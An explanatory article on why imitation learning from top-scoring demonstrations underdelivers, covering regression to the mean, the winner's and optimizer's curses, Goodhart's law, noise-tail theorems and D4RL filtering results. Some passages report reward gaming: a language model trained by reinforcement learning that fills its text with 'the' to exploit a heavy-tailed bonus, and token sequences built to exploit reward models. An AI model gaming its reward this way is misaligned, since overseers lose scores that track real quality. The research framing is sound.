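# Luck and skill in imitation learning from top-scoring demonstrations

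## Filtering demonstrations by score, and why the best scores mislead

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone else's behavior, such as a game episode, the trajectory of a robot arm or a written answer. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to teach the model to reproduce the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Demonstrations differ in quality, so people who train these models often rank the demonstrations by a measure such as game return, a human rating or upvotes, and train only on the top ones. Because the measure is noisy, the top demonstrations ranked highly partly because of luck, and a model trained on them tends to perform worse than their scores suggest.

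Suppose a researcher has a thousand recorded episodes of a video game, played by players of mixed ability, with an average score of 50 points. The researcher sorts the episodes by return, the total reward collected in an episode, and trains a clone on the top hundred, which average 80. Even a clone that copied those hundred perfectly would probably average less than 80. The game has random elements, such as where enemies appear and which bonuses drop, and most of the top hundred episodes combined good play with good luck. The clone copies the play, but the random elements are drawn again in each new episode. If luck accounted for half of the 30-point lead, the clone should average about 65.

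A demonstration's score is U = V + X, where V is skill and X is noise. The researcher ranks demonstrations by U, their measured quality. Skill is the average score the same behavior would earn with fresh luck and fresh raters, and noise is the rest of the score. The kept fraction, p, is the share of the data that passes the filter, and p = 0.1 in the example.

Skill here means the quality of the recorded behavior, not the ability of the person who produced it. If a clumsy player finds a good route by accident, the route still counts toward V, because a clone can follow it. A bonus that happened to appear behind the third door counts toward X. For a written answer, the soundness of the reasoning is part of V, while the good mood of its only rater is part of X.

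### Why anyone filters

Plain cloning does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Light, Liu and Hu (2024) write its training loss as a weighted sum of the distances between the model's predicted action and the demonstrator's action at every recorded moment. Normally every moment has weight 1, so the model minimizes this loss by matching the typical behavior in the data, including mistakes. If most of the players were mediocre, the clone will be too. Filtering changes only the weights. A moment gets weight 1 if its episode's return reaches a threshold b and 0 otherwise, with b set so that a chosen percentage of the data is kept.

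*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method under the name Percentile Behavior Cloning, or %BC. The paper introduced a model that generates actions to match a return the user asks for, and Chen and colleagues built %BC to check whether that model was in effect cloning a good subset of its data. %BC applies behavioral cloning to the top X% of timesteps, ranked by the return of the episode each came from. If good episodes run longer than bad ones, the top 10% of timesteps holds fewer than 10% of the episodes. At X = 100 this is plain cloning, and as X goes to zero it becomes cloning of the single best trajectory. Chen and colleagues described the choice of X as a trade-off between the better generalization that more data brings and the focus that a good subset brings. They saw no way to find the best X except to run the clones in the environment, which someone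 working from a fixed dataset cannot do, so they offered %BC as a diagnostic rather than a practical method.

That trade-off would exist even if returns contained no luck. Luck adds a separate problem, which people in other fields had encountered long before anyone trained a model to imitate game episodes.

### Tall parents, oil leases and the best of ten options

Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". The population average was 68¼ inches, and on average children deviated from it by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did. Parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it. The same pattern, called regression to the mean, held for short parents, whose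 children were short but closer to average.

Galton attributed regression to ancestry. A child inherits something from remote ancestors, who are average as a group, and this dilutes the parents' contribution. But he also read his table in the other direction and found that the mid-parents of exceptional men deviated only one-third as much as the men themselves. (The fraction is smaller because mid-parents, as averages of two people, vary less than individuals.) Sons pass nothing on to their fathers, so dilution can't fully explain regression. It appears whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, whichever one is used to select the cases. Galton himself explained the reverse case. Middling parents so outnumber exceptional ones that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of middling parents than the ordinary son of exceptional ones. The same reasoning applies to the thousand episodes.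 Middling players far outnumber excellent ones, so a fair number of the very high returns will come from middling players on a good day.

In the winner's curse, unlike in Galton's table, someone makes a choice and loses by it. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each has its experts estimate the value, and the estimates are right on average but vary widely. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner's experts tend to have guessed too high, and winning is evidence that they did. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper that formally modeled and confirmed the hypothesis, quotes the point that matters most for filtering, which is that a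 company's estimates can be correct on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins.

The effect is easy to produce in an experiment. Thaler reports that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01. Field evidence is harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money, though 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have made more by bidding lower.

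Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the harsher form, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still profit. The curse in filtered cloning is usually the milder form. The hundred best episodes contain better play than the other nine hundred, and cloning them may be the right decision, but anyone who expects the clone to average 80 will be disappointed. Atlantic countered the curse by discounting its bids to about 30 percent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty, according to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists.

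James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that the disappointment seen in auctions does not depend on rival bidders, and they called the effect without rivals the optimizer's curse. It arises when one person has an unbiased estimate of each of several options and takes the option with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their central example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who trusts it will on average be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and it keeps growing, though ever more slowly, as options are added.

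The general proof is short. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left-hand step holds because b has the highest true value, and the right-hand step holds because a has the highest estimate. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, and its estimate is unbiased, so the last term averages zero. The first term, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. An option can also be a set of items. If a is the hundred episodes with the highest total return and b is the hundred with the highest total skill, the same inequality applies to the filter.

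Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. When their true values differ widely, the highest estimate usually belongs to the best option, and the disappointment is smaller. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for this case, and the pattern held.) Errors that the options share also do less harm. If the whole batch of episodes came from an easy version of the game, every return is too high, but luck has no more effect on the ranking.

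### Goodhart's law and its regressional type

Writers on AI alignment usually discuss this shortfall under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, distinguish four ways in which a proxy U can fail someone who wants the goal V:

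- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. This is U = V + X again. Where U is large, V is probably large, but X is probably large too, and V is predictably smaller than U.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. If the highest returns in a game all came from a bug in the score counter, a strict filter would keep only the episodes with the bug.
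- Causal: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who changes the grades has not changed what the pupils know.
- Adversarial: someone else with different goals exploits the proxy. People who know that upvotes decide which answers count may write for upvotes.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator sets a threshold and admits everything whose metric reaches it, as a return filter does. In their account, this kind of selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, while the causal effect requires an intervention. Filtering a finished dataset is not an intervention, so the main concerns are noise and unusual cases at extreme scores, along with any gaming by the demonstrators before the recording ended.

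*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay answering Garrabrant, argues that the regressional effect does not deserve Goodhart's name. Its example is a scout who picks basketball players by height alone. He will miss the best player, who may be only 6′3″, but a seven-footer is still better on average than someone of 6′3″. Height was a decent, imperfect measure before the scout relied on it, and it is no worse among the very tall, so the relationship has not collapsed. The essay would keep the term for failures that go beyond the error anyone should expect from an imperfect proxy, though it allows that the regressional type might qualify if that error turns out larger than people naively expect. Manheim replied in the comments mainly by pointing to the joint paper and to later work. The joint paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and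 proxy. The case it presents as most fundamental fits this definition awkwardly, because raising the threshold in that model still raises the expected value of the goal.

As the essay concedes, a correlation coefficient usually falls when one looks only at the top of the range, and the fall can be large. Suppose that skill and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation between score and skill is then 0.71 over all demonstrations, 0.38 within the top tenth by score, and 0.30 within the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines weak Goodhart as the case where the correlation within the top fraction approaches zero, and strong Goodhart as the case where it turns negative. Even normally distributed noise meets the weak definition. Yet an extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of skill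 at every level, and the average skill of the kept group keeps rising as the filter tightens. The correlation drops because the filter removes most of the variation in scores but leaves much of the noise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore treats the correlation as only a first check and examines the expected value of the goal among the selected items.

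That expected value matters more than the name when choosing what fraction of demonstrations to keep. The objection holds for normal noise, where a stricter filter always finds more skilled demonstrations and the only mistake is to believe their scores, but it does not hold for every kind of noise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the theory that when the error has heavy enough tails relative to the goal, further selection stops helping and can eventually make the outcome worse.

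Another option is to correct the error. Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, then choosing by the result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat for this reason, but adds that the Bayesian estimate can be trusted only if the model's hypotheses include the truth. Ben-Haim raises a more practical objection, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

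People who train on scored demonstrations respond to this problem in four ways. Some keep only the top few percent, reasoning that these are still better on average than the rest, even if luck raised their scores. Others prefer a moderate cut-off, because beyond some point a stricter one adds little skill and discards data the learner needs. A third group keeps every demonstration so that the model can learn from the difference between good and bad ones. A fourth group thinks the ranking itself is the problem and would correct each score for noise before deciding what to keep.

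## How much of a top score is noise

The estimate of 65 points for a clone of the top hundred game episodes assumed that luck accounted for half of their 30-point lead. Luck's actual share depends on how much luck varies between demonstrations compared with skill. If both follow normal distributions, a short calculation gives the exact share.

### Normal skill and normal noise

Let skill V have mean μ and standard deviation σ_V, and let noise X have mean zero and standard deviation σ_X. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that good play is neither luckier nor unluckier than bad play. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X². The reliability r is the share of this variance that comes from skill:

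r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

A demonstration with score u then has an expected skill of

E[V | U = u] = μ + r(u − μ).

When σ_V and σ_X are equal, this follows from symmetry. Skill and luck vary in the same way, and the score is only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of the lead. For other values, the proof uses the remainder V − rU. Its covariance with U is σ_V² − rσ_U² = 0, and jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages (1 − r)μ at every score. Adding ru gives the formula.

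A filter keeps a whole range of scores, so the next step is to average over that range. Let z_p be the threshold that a fraction p of the scores exceed, in standard deviations above the mean score. The mean of the kept scores, in the same units, is the selection intensity, a term from animal and plant breeding:

i(p) = φ(z_p) / p,

where φ is the standard normal density. (The mean is the integral of zφ(z) from z_p upward, divided by p. The slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(z_p).) The kept group's mean score is therefore i(p)σ_U above μ. Because expected skill rises in a straight line with the score, a share r of that lead is skill and a share 1 − r is noise.

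Neither share depends on p. If r = 0.5, luck makes up half of the lead in both the top half and the top thousandth of the data. A stricter filter selects demonstrations that are both luckier and more skilled, in the same proportion. The table shows this case with μ = 0 and σ_V = σ_X = 1.

| Kept fraction | Mean score | Mean skill | Mean noise | Mean skill if ranked by skill itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
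| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.755 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Because σ_V = 1, the last column is also the selection intensity. In the game example, where the average was 50 points, a lead of 30 for the top tenth implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The ten best episodes should then average about 96 points, and a clone that reproduced their play exactly should average about 73. Moving from the top hundred to the top ten raises the scores by 16 points but the skill by only 8. In the table, going from 10% to 1% adds 0.64 to mean skill, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.50, though each step discards nine-tenths of the remaining data. Whether the extra skill is worth the lost data depends on how much data the learner needs.

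The middle and last columns show that noise multiplies the gain in skill by √r, which is 0.71 here, so the top tenth by score is about as skilled on average as the top 26% by skill. Slightly less than half of the top tenth by score belongs to the top tenth by skill. Still, few of the kept demonstrations have below-average skill. When r = 0.5, their share is exactly p/2, or one in twenty in the top tenth.

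The factor √r is the correlation between score and skill. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give the general formula for the mean skill of the kept group, which depends on this correlation and the fraction kept. Doubling σ_X to 2 lowers reliability to 0.2 and the top tenth's mean skill to 0.78, while halving it to 0.5 raises them to 0.8 and 1.57. Lu and Smits also prove that, at a fixed kept fraction, scaling up the noise never raises the mean skill of the kept group, for any joint distribution of skill and noise, even if the two are related.

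If the researcher instead keeps every episode above a fixed score, extra noise changes how many episodes pass and can raise their mean skill. Lu and Smits find that, with independent normal noise, the mean rises only if the threshold is so low that a noiseless filter would keep more than about 80% of the data. Researchers selecting top demonstrations set the threshold much higher.

### Noise with other distributions

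Game scores often contain jackpots, and ratings often have a ceiling, so the noise may be far from normally distributed. Even then, as long as noise is independent of skill, the mean skill of the kept group is at least as high as that of the unfiltered data, whatever the threshold.

To prove that keeping only top-scoring demonstrations can't lower their mean skill, let g(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) be the chance that a demonstration of skill v has enough luck X to reach the threshold t. A more skilled demonstration needs less luck to pass, so g never falls as v rises. The mean skill of the kept group is E[V g(V)] / E[g(V)], which exceeds the unfiltered mean by Cov(V, g(V)) / E[g(V)]. Now draw two demonstrations independently at random, with skills V and V′. The product (V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′)) is never negative, because the more skilled demonstration has at least as good a chance of passing. The average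 of that product is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

A stricter filter is not always better than a looser one. Suppose that half of the episodes contain play worth 0 points and half contain play worth 1 point, and that one episode in a hundred, chosen at random, also receives a jackpot of 10 points. A threshold of 1 point keeps about half of the episodes, and the play in them is worth 0.99 points on average. A threshold of 10 points keeps only the 1% of episodes with jackpots. Since the jackpots are random, the play in those episodes is worth 0.5 points on average, the same as in the unfiltered data.

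If the noise is independent of skill and has a log-concave density, raising the score cutoff never lowers the mean skill of the demonstrations that pass it. A density is log-concave if its logarithm, drawn as a curve, never bends upward. The normal, uniform, logistic and exponential densities all qualify, but the density of noise that is usually small and occasionally very large does not.

The proof treats the stricter cut as a second filter on the group that passed the first. When the threshold rises from t to t′, a fraction P(X ≥ t′ − v) / P(X ≥ t − v) of the demonstrations with skill v that passed at t also pass at t′. The logarithm of this fraction changes with v at the rate h(t′ − v) − h(t − v), where h(x) is the hazard rate, the density of the noise at x divided by the chance of noise of at least x. The hazard rate of log-concave noise never falls as x rises, so the difference is zero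 or positive. More skilled members of the kept group therefore pass the second filter at least as often as less skilled ones, and the covariance argument applies again. Economists study the same question when they ask whether employers or schools gain from stricter cut-offs, and Lu and Smits cite Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) and Heinsalu (2020) on it.

Exponential noise is a borderline case because its hazard rate is constant. Once the threshold is higher than nearly all of the skill levels, raising it removes the same fraction of demonstrations at every level of skill, and mean skill stops growing. If skill is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is exponential with the same standard deviation, reliability is again 0.5, but the mean skill of the kept group never exceeds 1.0, however strict the filter. With normal noise, the top tenth already reaches 1.24. Two scores can therefore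 be equally reliable over the whole dataset but differ greatly in how far their top scores can be trusted.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed noise

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that a learned scoring model rates highly. But its Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens to the average of V among cases with U ≥ t, the cases a score filter selects, as t rises without limit. Both theorems assume that skill and noise are independent and that skill has a finite mean.

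Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed noise, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential allows. The exact condition is slightly stronger. The noise must be subexponential, meaning that the chance that the sum of two independent draws exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single draw does. In other words, when the sum is very large, one of the two draws is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. The noise must also have a heavier tail than the skill, such that t^a · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some exponent a greater than 1. Under these conditions,

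E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The highest scorers are then, on average, no more skilled than anyone else. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 6 covers noise with a very light tail. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, and skill has no upper bound, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

Normal noise meets this condition, but exponential noise does not, because the ratio stays at a constant above zero. This is why mean skill could level off at 1.0.

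The difference arises because the shape of the tails determines the most likely way to reach an extreme score. If skill and noise are both normal with equal spread, a total of 6 standard deviations could come from 3 of skill and 3 of luck, or from average skill and 6 of luck. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so very high scorers tend to be both skilled and lucky. If the tails are heavy instead, with the chance of exceeding x falling like e^(−√x), one contribution of 100 has a chance of about e^(−10), while two contributions of 50 have a combined chance of about e^(−14). An extreme total then usually comes from a single source, which is luck if the noise has the heavier tail.

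The full proof of Theorem 5 makes this precise by dividing the possible values of skill into four ranges, using a boundary that grows slowly with the threshold:

- Very low skill would require even more luck than the threshold itself, and is rare to begin with.
- Ordinary skill makes little difference to the chance of passing, because a heavy tail is nearly flat at that distance. Within this range, the kept group looks like the unfiltered data.
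- Moderately high skill would have to coincide with moderately large luck, which is much rarer than one large piece of luck.
- Skill close to the threshold is too rare, since skill has the lighter tail.

Almost all of the kept group therefore falls in the second range, and its mean skill approaches the ordinary mean.

For Theorem 6, Kwa and colleagues choose any skill level c and compare demonstrations with skill below c to those with skill above c + 1. To pass the threshold t, the first group needs at least t − c of luck, while the second needs at most t − c − 1. When luck has very light tails, getting that extra unit becomes almost impossible as t grows, so almost none of the kept demonstrations have skill below c. This holds for every c, so the mean skill of the kept group grows without limit as t rises.

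A filter on real data never reaches the limit, so it matters where the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated this. They drew up to 65,536 artificial items, took the one with the highest score, and repeated the process 100 times. Choosing the best of N items is similar to keeping the top 1/N of a dataset. When the noise had a finite variance, they set the standard deviation of skill at twice that of the noise, which gives a reliability of 0.8. With normal noise, the winner's skill kept rising with N. They also tried six combinations with heavy-tailed noise, either lognormal or Student t. In five of them, skill rose at first and began to fall when N was about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked around 100,000. With noise from the Lévy distribution, which has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never clearly helped.

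Those five declines began when the filter kept roughly 1% to 0.1% of demonstrations, even though skill accounted for most of the variation in scores. A researcher who keeps the top tenth might never notice the problem, but one who keeps the top ten of ten thousand would already be past the peak. Independence still limits the damage, since even in Theorem 5 mean skill falls back only to the unfiltered mean. A perfect clone of the kept group would therefore do no worse than a perfect clone of the full group, but it would have to be trained on a tiny fraction of the data.

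### How heavy the tails are in practice

There are more measurements of reward models than of game returns. A reward model predicts how people would rate a text, and developers use it as an automatic rater. Kwa and colleagues examined two, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They fed both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most of these tests, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. An automated search for texts with unusually high scores found only modest scores. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models were consistent with light-tailed error, though they had measured the tail of the score, not of the error itself.

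That was in 2024, with models that are now small and old, and newer work makes the question look harder. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, near zero for exponential or normal ones, and negative for scores with a hard upper limit. Zhou had four language models continue 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to give every continuation a probability of being toxic. The tail index of these probabilities was between about 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the index was between −0.18 and 0, because the apparent heavy tail had come from scores bunching up near the limit of 1.

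A small sample caused another false alarm in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, where disturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 cases beyond the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts if the tail means the top 5%. A dataset of 1,000 episodes has only 50 cases in its top 5%, so the scores alone are unlikely to show whether the tail is dangerous.

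Converting to log-odds also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a percentile filter would keep the same texts either way. We therefore can't judge how good the kept texts are from how heavy-tailed the raw scores are. Their quality depends on how often luck, rather than skill, puts a demonstration at the top of the ranking.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that commonly used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy-tailed rewards, they had to create them by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power before training a language model on it. As that model moved away from its starting point, a second, stronger reward model scored its answers higher at first and then much lower. Heavier tails also appeared without this manipulation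 when they trained a model to search for token sequences that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Such sequences can be nonsense and still score very well. This suggests that strict filtering is safer for answers people wrote without a reward model in mind than for answers from a model trained against the same scorer.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum, whereas the heavy tail of Theorem 5 consists of a few scores far above all the others. So although its recommendation of strict selection for light tails and more cautious selection for heavy ones sounds like the advice that follows from Theorems 5 and 6, it concerns a different kind of heavy tail.

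The largest recent measurement points to a different problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, a wider spread is enough for wrong answers to dominate the extreme top, and choosing the best of N gets worse once N passes roughly

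N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers lead by 1 point on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, N* is about 260. No heavy tail is involved. The trouble comes from unequal noise, which breaks the assumption that noise is independent of skill, and with it the guarantee that filtering can't do worse than using all of the data.

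### Which noise a clone copies

A clone learns actions, so it inherits the noise in scores only if that noise is connected to what the demonstrators did. Suppose that a game offers a choice between a good action worth 1 point and a poor one worth half a point, and that 500 of a thousand players choose each. The game also gives a 5-point bonus to one player in ten, whatever they chose. The top hundred scores then belong to the players who got the bonus, about half of whom chose the good action. A clone trained on only these hundred players chooses the good action about half the time, just like a clone trained on all thousand. This kind of luck is unrelated to the players' actions, so the clone does not copy it. Its only effect is to make selecting for top scores less effective at selecting for skill.

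*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game with one action that always gives 1 point and two that give random amounts. Models that choose actions to match a requested return, such as the Decision Transformer, fail in this game even with unlimited data, because some of the high returns in their training data came from lucky gambles. Filtering episodes by return can fail in the same way. Suppose a gamble gives 5 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. If 500 players take the safe point and 500 gamble, about 50 of the gamblers win, and their episodes make up the top 5%. A clone of those episodes gambles every time and averages 0.5 points, while a clone of the whole dataset averages 0.75. A looser filter that keeps every episode with at least 1 point retains the 500 safe players and the 50 winners, and its clone averages about 0.95.

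The strict filter has lowered mean skill below the unfiltered mean, which the covariance proof seemed to rule out. The proof assumed that a more skilled demonstration is always at least as likely to pass. Here the worse action has a one in ten chance of reaching 5 points, and the better action has none. The clone copies the winners' decision to gamble but not their luck. Kwa and colleagues give a light-tailed counterexample in which noise averages zero at every level of skill but affects only demonstrations of middling skill. In that case, the mean skill of the highest scorers also returns to the overall mean.

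Much of the luck in real recordings falls between these cases, because it changes the situations a demonstrator meets. The fastest recorded drives across a city may be fast mainly because the roads were empty. A clone trained on them will not necessarily drive on empty roads, and it has seen few examples of how to brake for traffic.

Raters' tastes cause the same problem with written answers. If one rater likes bullet points and happens to rate many of the answers that use them, those answers rise to the top and a clone learns to write bullet points. A new rater without that taste will not reward the clone for them. If nearly all raters share the taste, the higher ratings are not noise in the sense of U = V + X, because new raters would give them again, so the clone will earn them too. But the ratings will still differ from the quality they should measure, and averaging over more raters will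 not remove that error.

When a reward model is the only rater, a clone can learn to reproduce whatever causes its errors, because the model normally gives a text the same score each time and its mistakes therefore depend only on what the text contains. In one test on mathematics problems where the reward model failed to pick out correct answers, *Whether or Where?* (2026) found that the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations and less often contained a final answer that a program could extract. The features that earn top scores may therefore not be the obvious ones, since people often suspect reward models of favoring long answers. The comparison shows which kinds of answers scored highest, but not which features caused the scores.

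Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning and added a heavy-tailed bonus to its reward that depended on how often it used the word "the". Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its reward passed one billion. Reinforcement learning can increase the reward much more than a filter can, because the model can produce new texts while a filter only chooses among existing ones. But if some existing texts already contain the rewarded quirk, a filter will favor them in the same way.

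When raters misjudge quality systematically, V can stand for true quality instead of expected score, and the error X may then be correlated with it. For normal distributions with covariance c between the two, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that, at high thresholds, the mean quality of the selected items grows in proportion to the threshold, with the factor

(σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

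When c = 0, this factor is the reliability r. The paper assumes that quality varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. If the error varies more and mostly favors weak answers, the factor can turn negative. With σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less quality, and a stricter filter keeps worse answers on average. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which the lowest-quality items tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected items falls to the lowest possible value, whereas independent noise could lower it only to the average of all items.

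## The case for keeping only the best few percent

If skill and noise are independent and normally distributed, luck accounts for the same share of the top scorers' lead over the average at every cut-off. People who favor strict filtering argue that luck therefore shrinks the gain from every filter by the same proportion, without changing their ranking. A model trained on the top 1% of demonstrations will still be better than one trained on the top 10%, as long as both copy their demonstrations equally well.

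Whether a strict filter works better depends on the amount of data. The top 1% of a thousand episodes is only ten episodes, but the top 1% of a million is ten thousand. If ten thousand episodes are enough for a model to copy the play in them, adding the other 990,000 mostly teaches it to play worse. With ample data, a strict filter should work better unless the noise has heavy tails or favors particular actions.

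### Cloning the best episodes of simulated robots

A 2021 experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this view. They tested %BC on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Researchers use D4RL to compare methods of offline reinforcement learning, which learn to act from a fixed dataset without further trials. The experiment covered three walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) and a reaching task called Reacher, for which Chen and colleagues recorded similar data themselves.

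Each robot had two datasets. The "medium" dataset holds a million timesteps from a single policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) that scored about a third as well as an expert. The "medium-replay" dataset holds the 25,000 to 400,000 timesteps that an agent collected while learning to reach that level. Chen and colleagues scaled the scores so that an expert gets 100.

Averaged over all eight datasets, the clones scored 56.7 when trained on the top 10% of the data, 52.7 on the top 25%, 49.4 on the top 40% and 39.5 on all of it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading offline method, averaged 43.5, which is 13 points below ordinary supervised learning on the top 10%. CQL learns to predict the future reward of each action and is designed to give low predictions for actions that are not in the data.

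The two kinds of dataset gave very different results, as the scores of Chen and colleagues show:

| Dataset | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.4 |
| Average of the four medium datasets | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 51.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 46.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 48.6 |
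| Walker, medium-replay | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| Reacher, medium-replay | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 19.0 |
| Average of the four medium-replay datasets | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 | 35.1 |

The whole benefit of filtering came from the medium-replay data, probably because returns reflect skill mainly in datasets of that kind. A single policy produced every medium episode, so skill hardly varies between episodes and a filter has little to select for. The medium-replay data range from an untrained agent's first attempts to competent play, so a high return usually means better play. This explanation is an inference, because nobody measured how reliable these returns are.

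Filtered cloning also scored much higher than plain cloning on a third kind of dataset, "medium-expert", which combines a million timesteps from the medium policy with a million from an expert. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the scores Emmons and colleagues obtained with filtered cloning on the three walking robots. These averaged 104.3 on medium-expert data, while the plain clones of Chen and colleagues averaged 58.7 on the same robots. On medium data, the filtered clones averaged 58.1 and the plain ones 61.4. The two teams used different code, so the three-point gap on medium data means little, but the difference in code is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap on medium-expert data.

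Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran eight other offline methods on 26 tasks. They also found that which method did well depended heavily on whether the data came from a few fixed agents or from the full training history of a learning agent.

In the medium-replay results, only Hopper and Reacher improved a great deal when the filter was tightened from the best 40% of the data to the best 10%. Keeping the best 40% produced all of the gain for HalfCheetah and most of it for Walker. Chen and colleagues tried nothing stricter than 10%, and on Atari games, where they had much less data, strict filters did worse than plain cloning.

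The Key-to-Door experiment came closer to testing the effect of keeping only the best few percent. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training episodes came from agents that moved at random, which succeeds 3.1% of the time, so a filter that keeps only the successes should keep about 30 episodes in a thousand. Agents trained to imitate only the successes succeeded 69.9% of the time when the dataset had 1,000 episodes and 95.1% when it had 10,000. Agents trained to imitate all the episodes succeeded less than 2% of the time with either dataset, and CQL about 13%.

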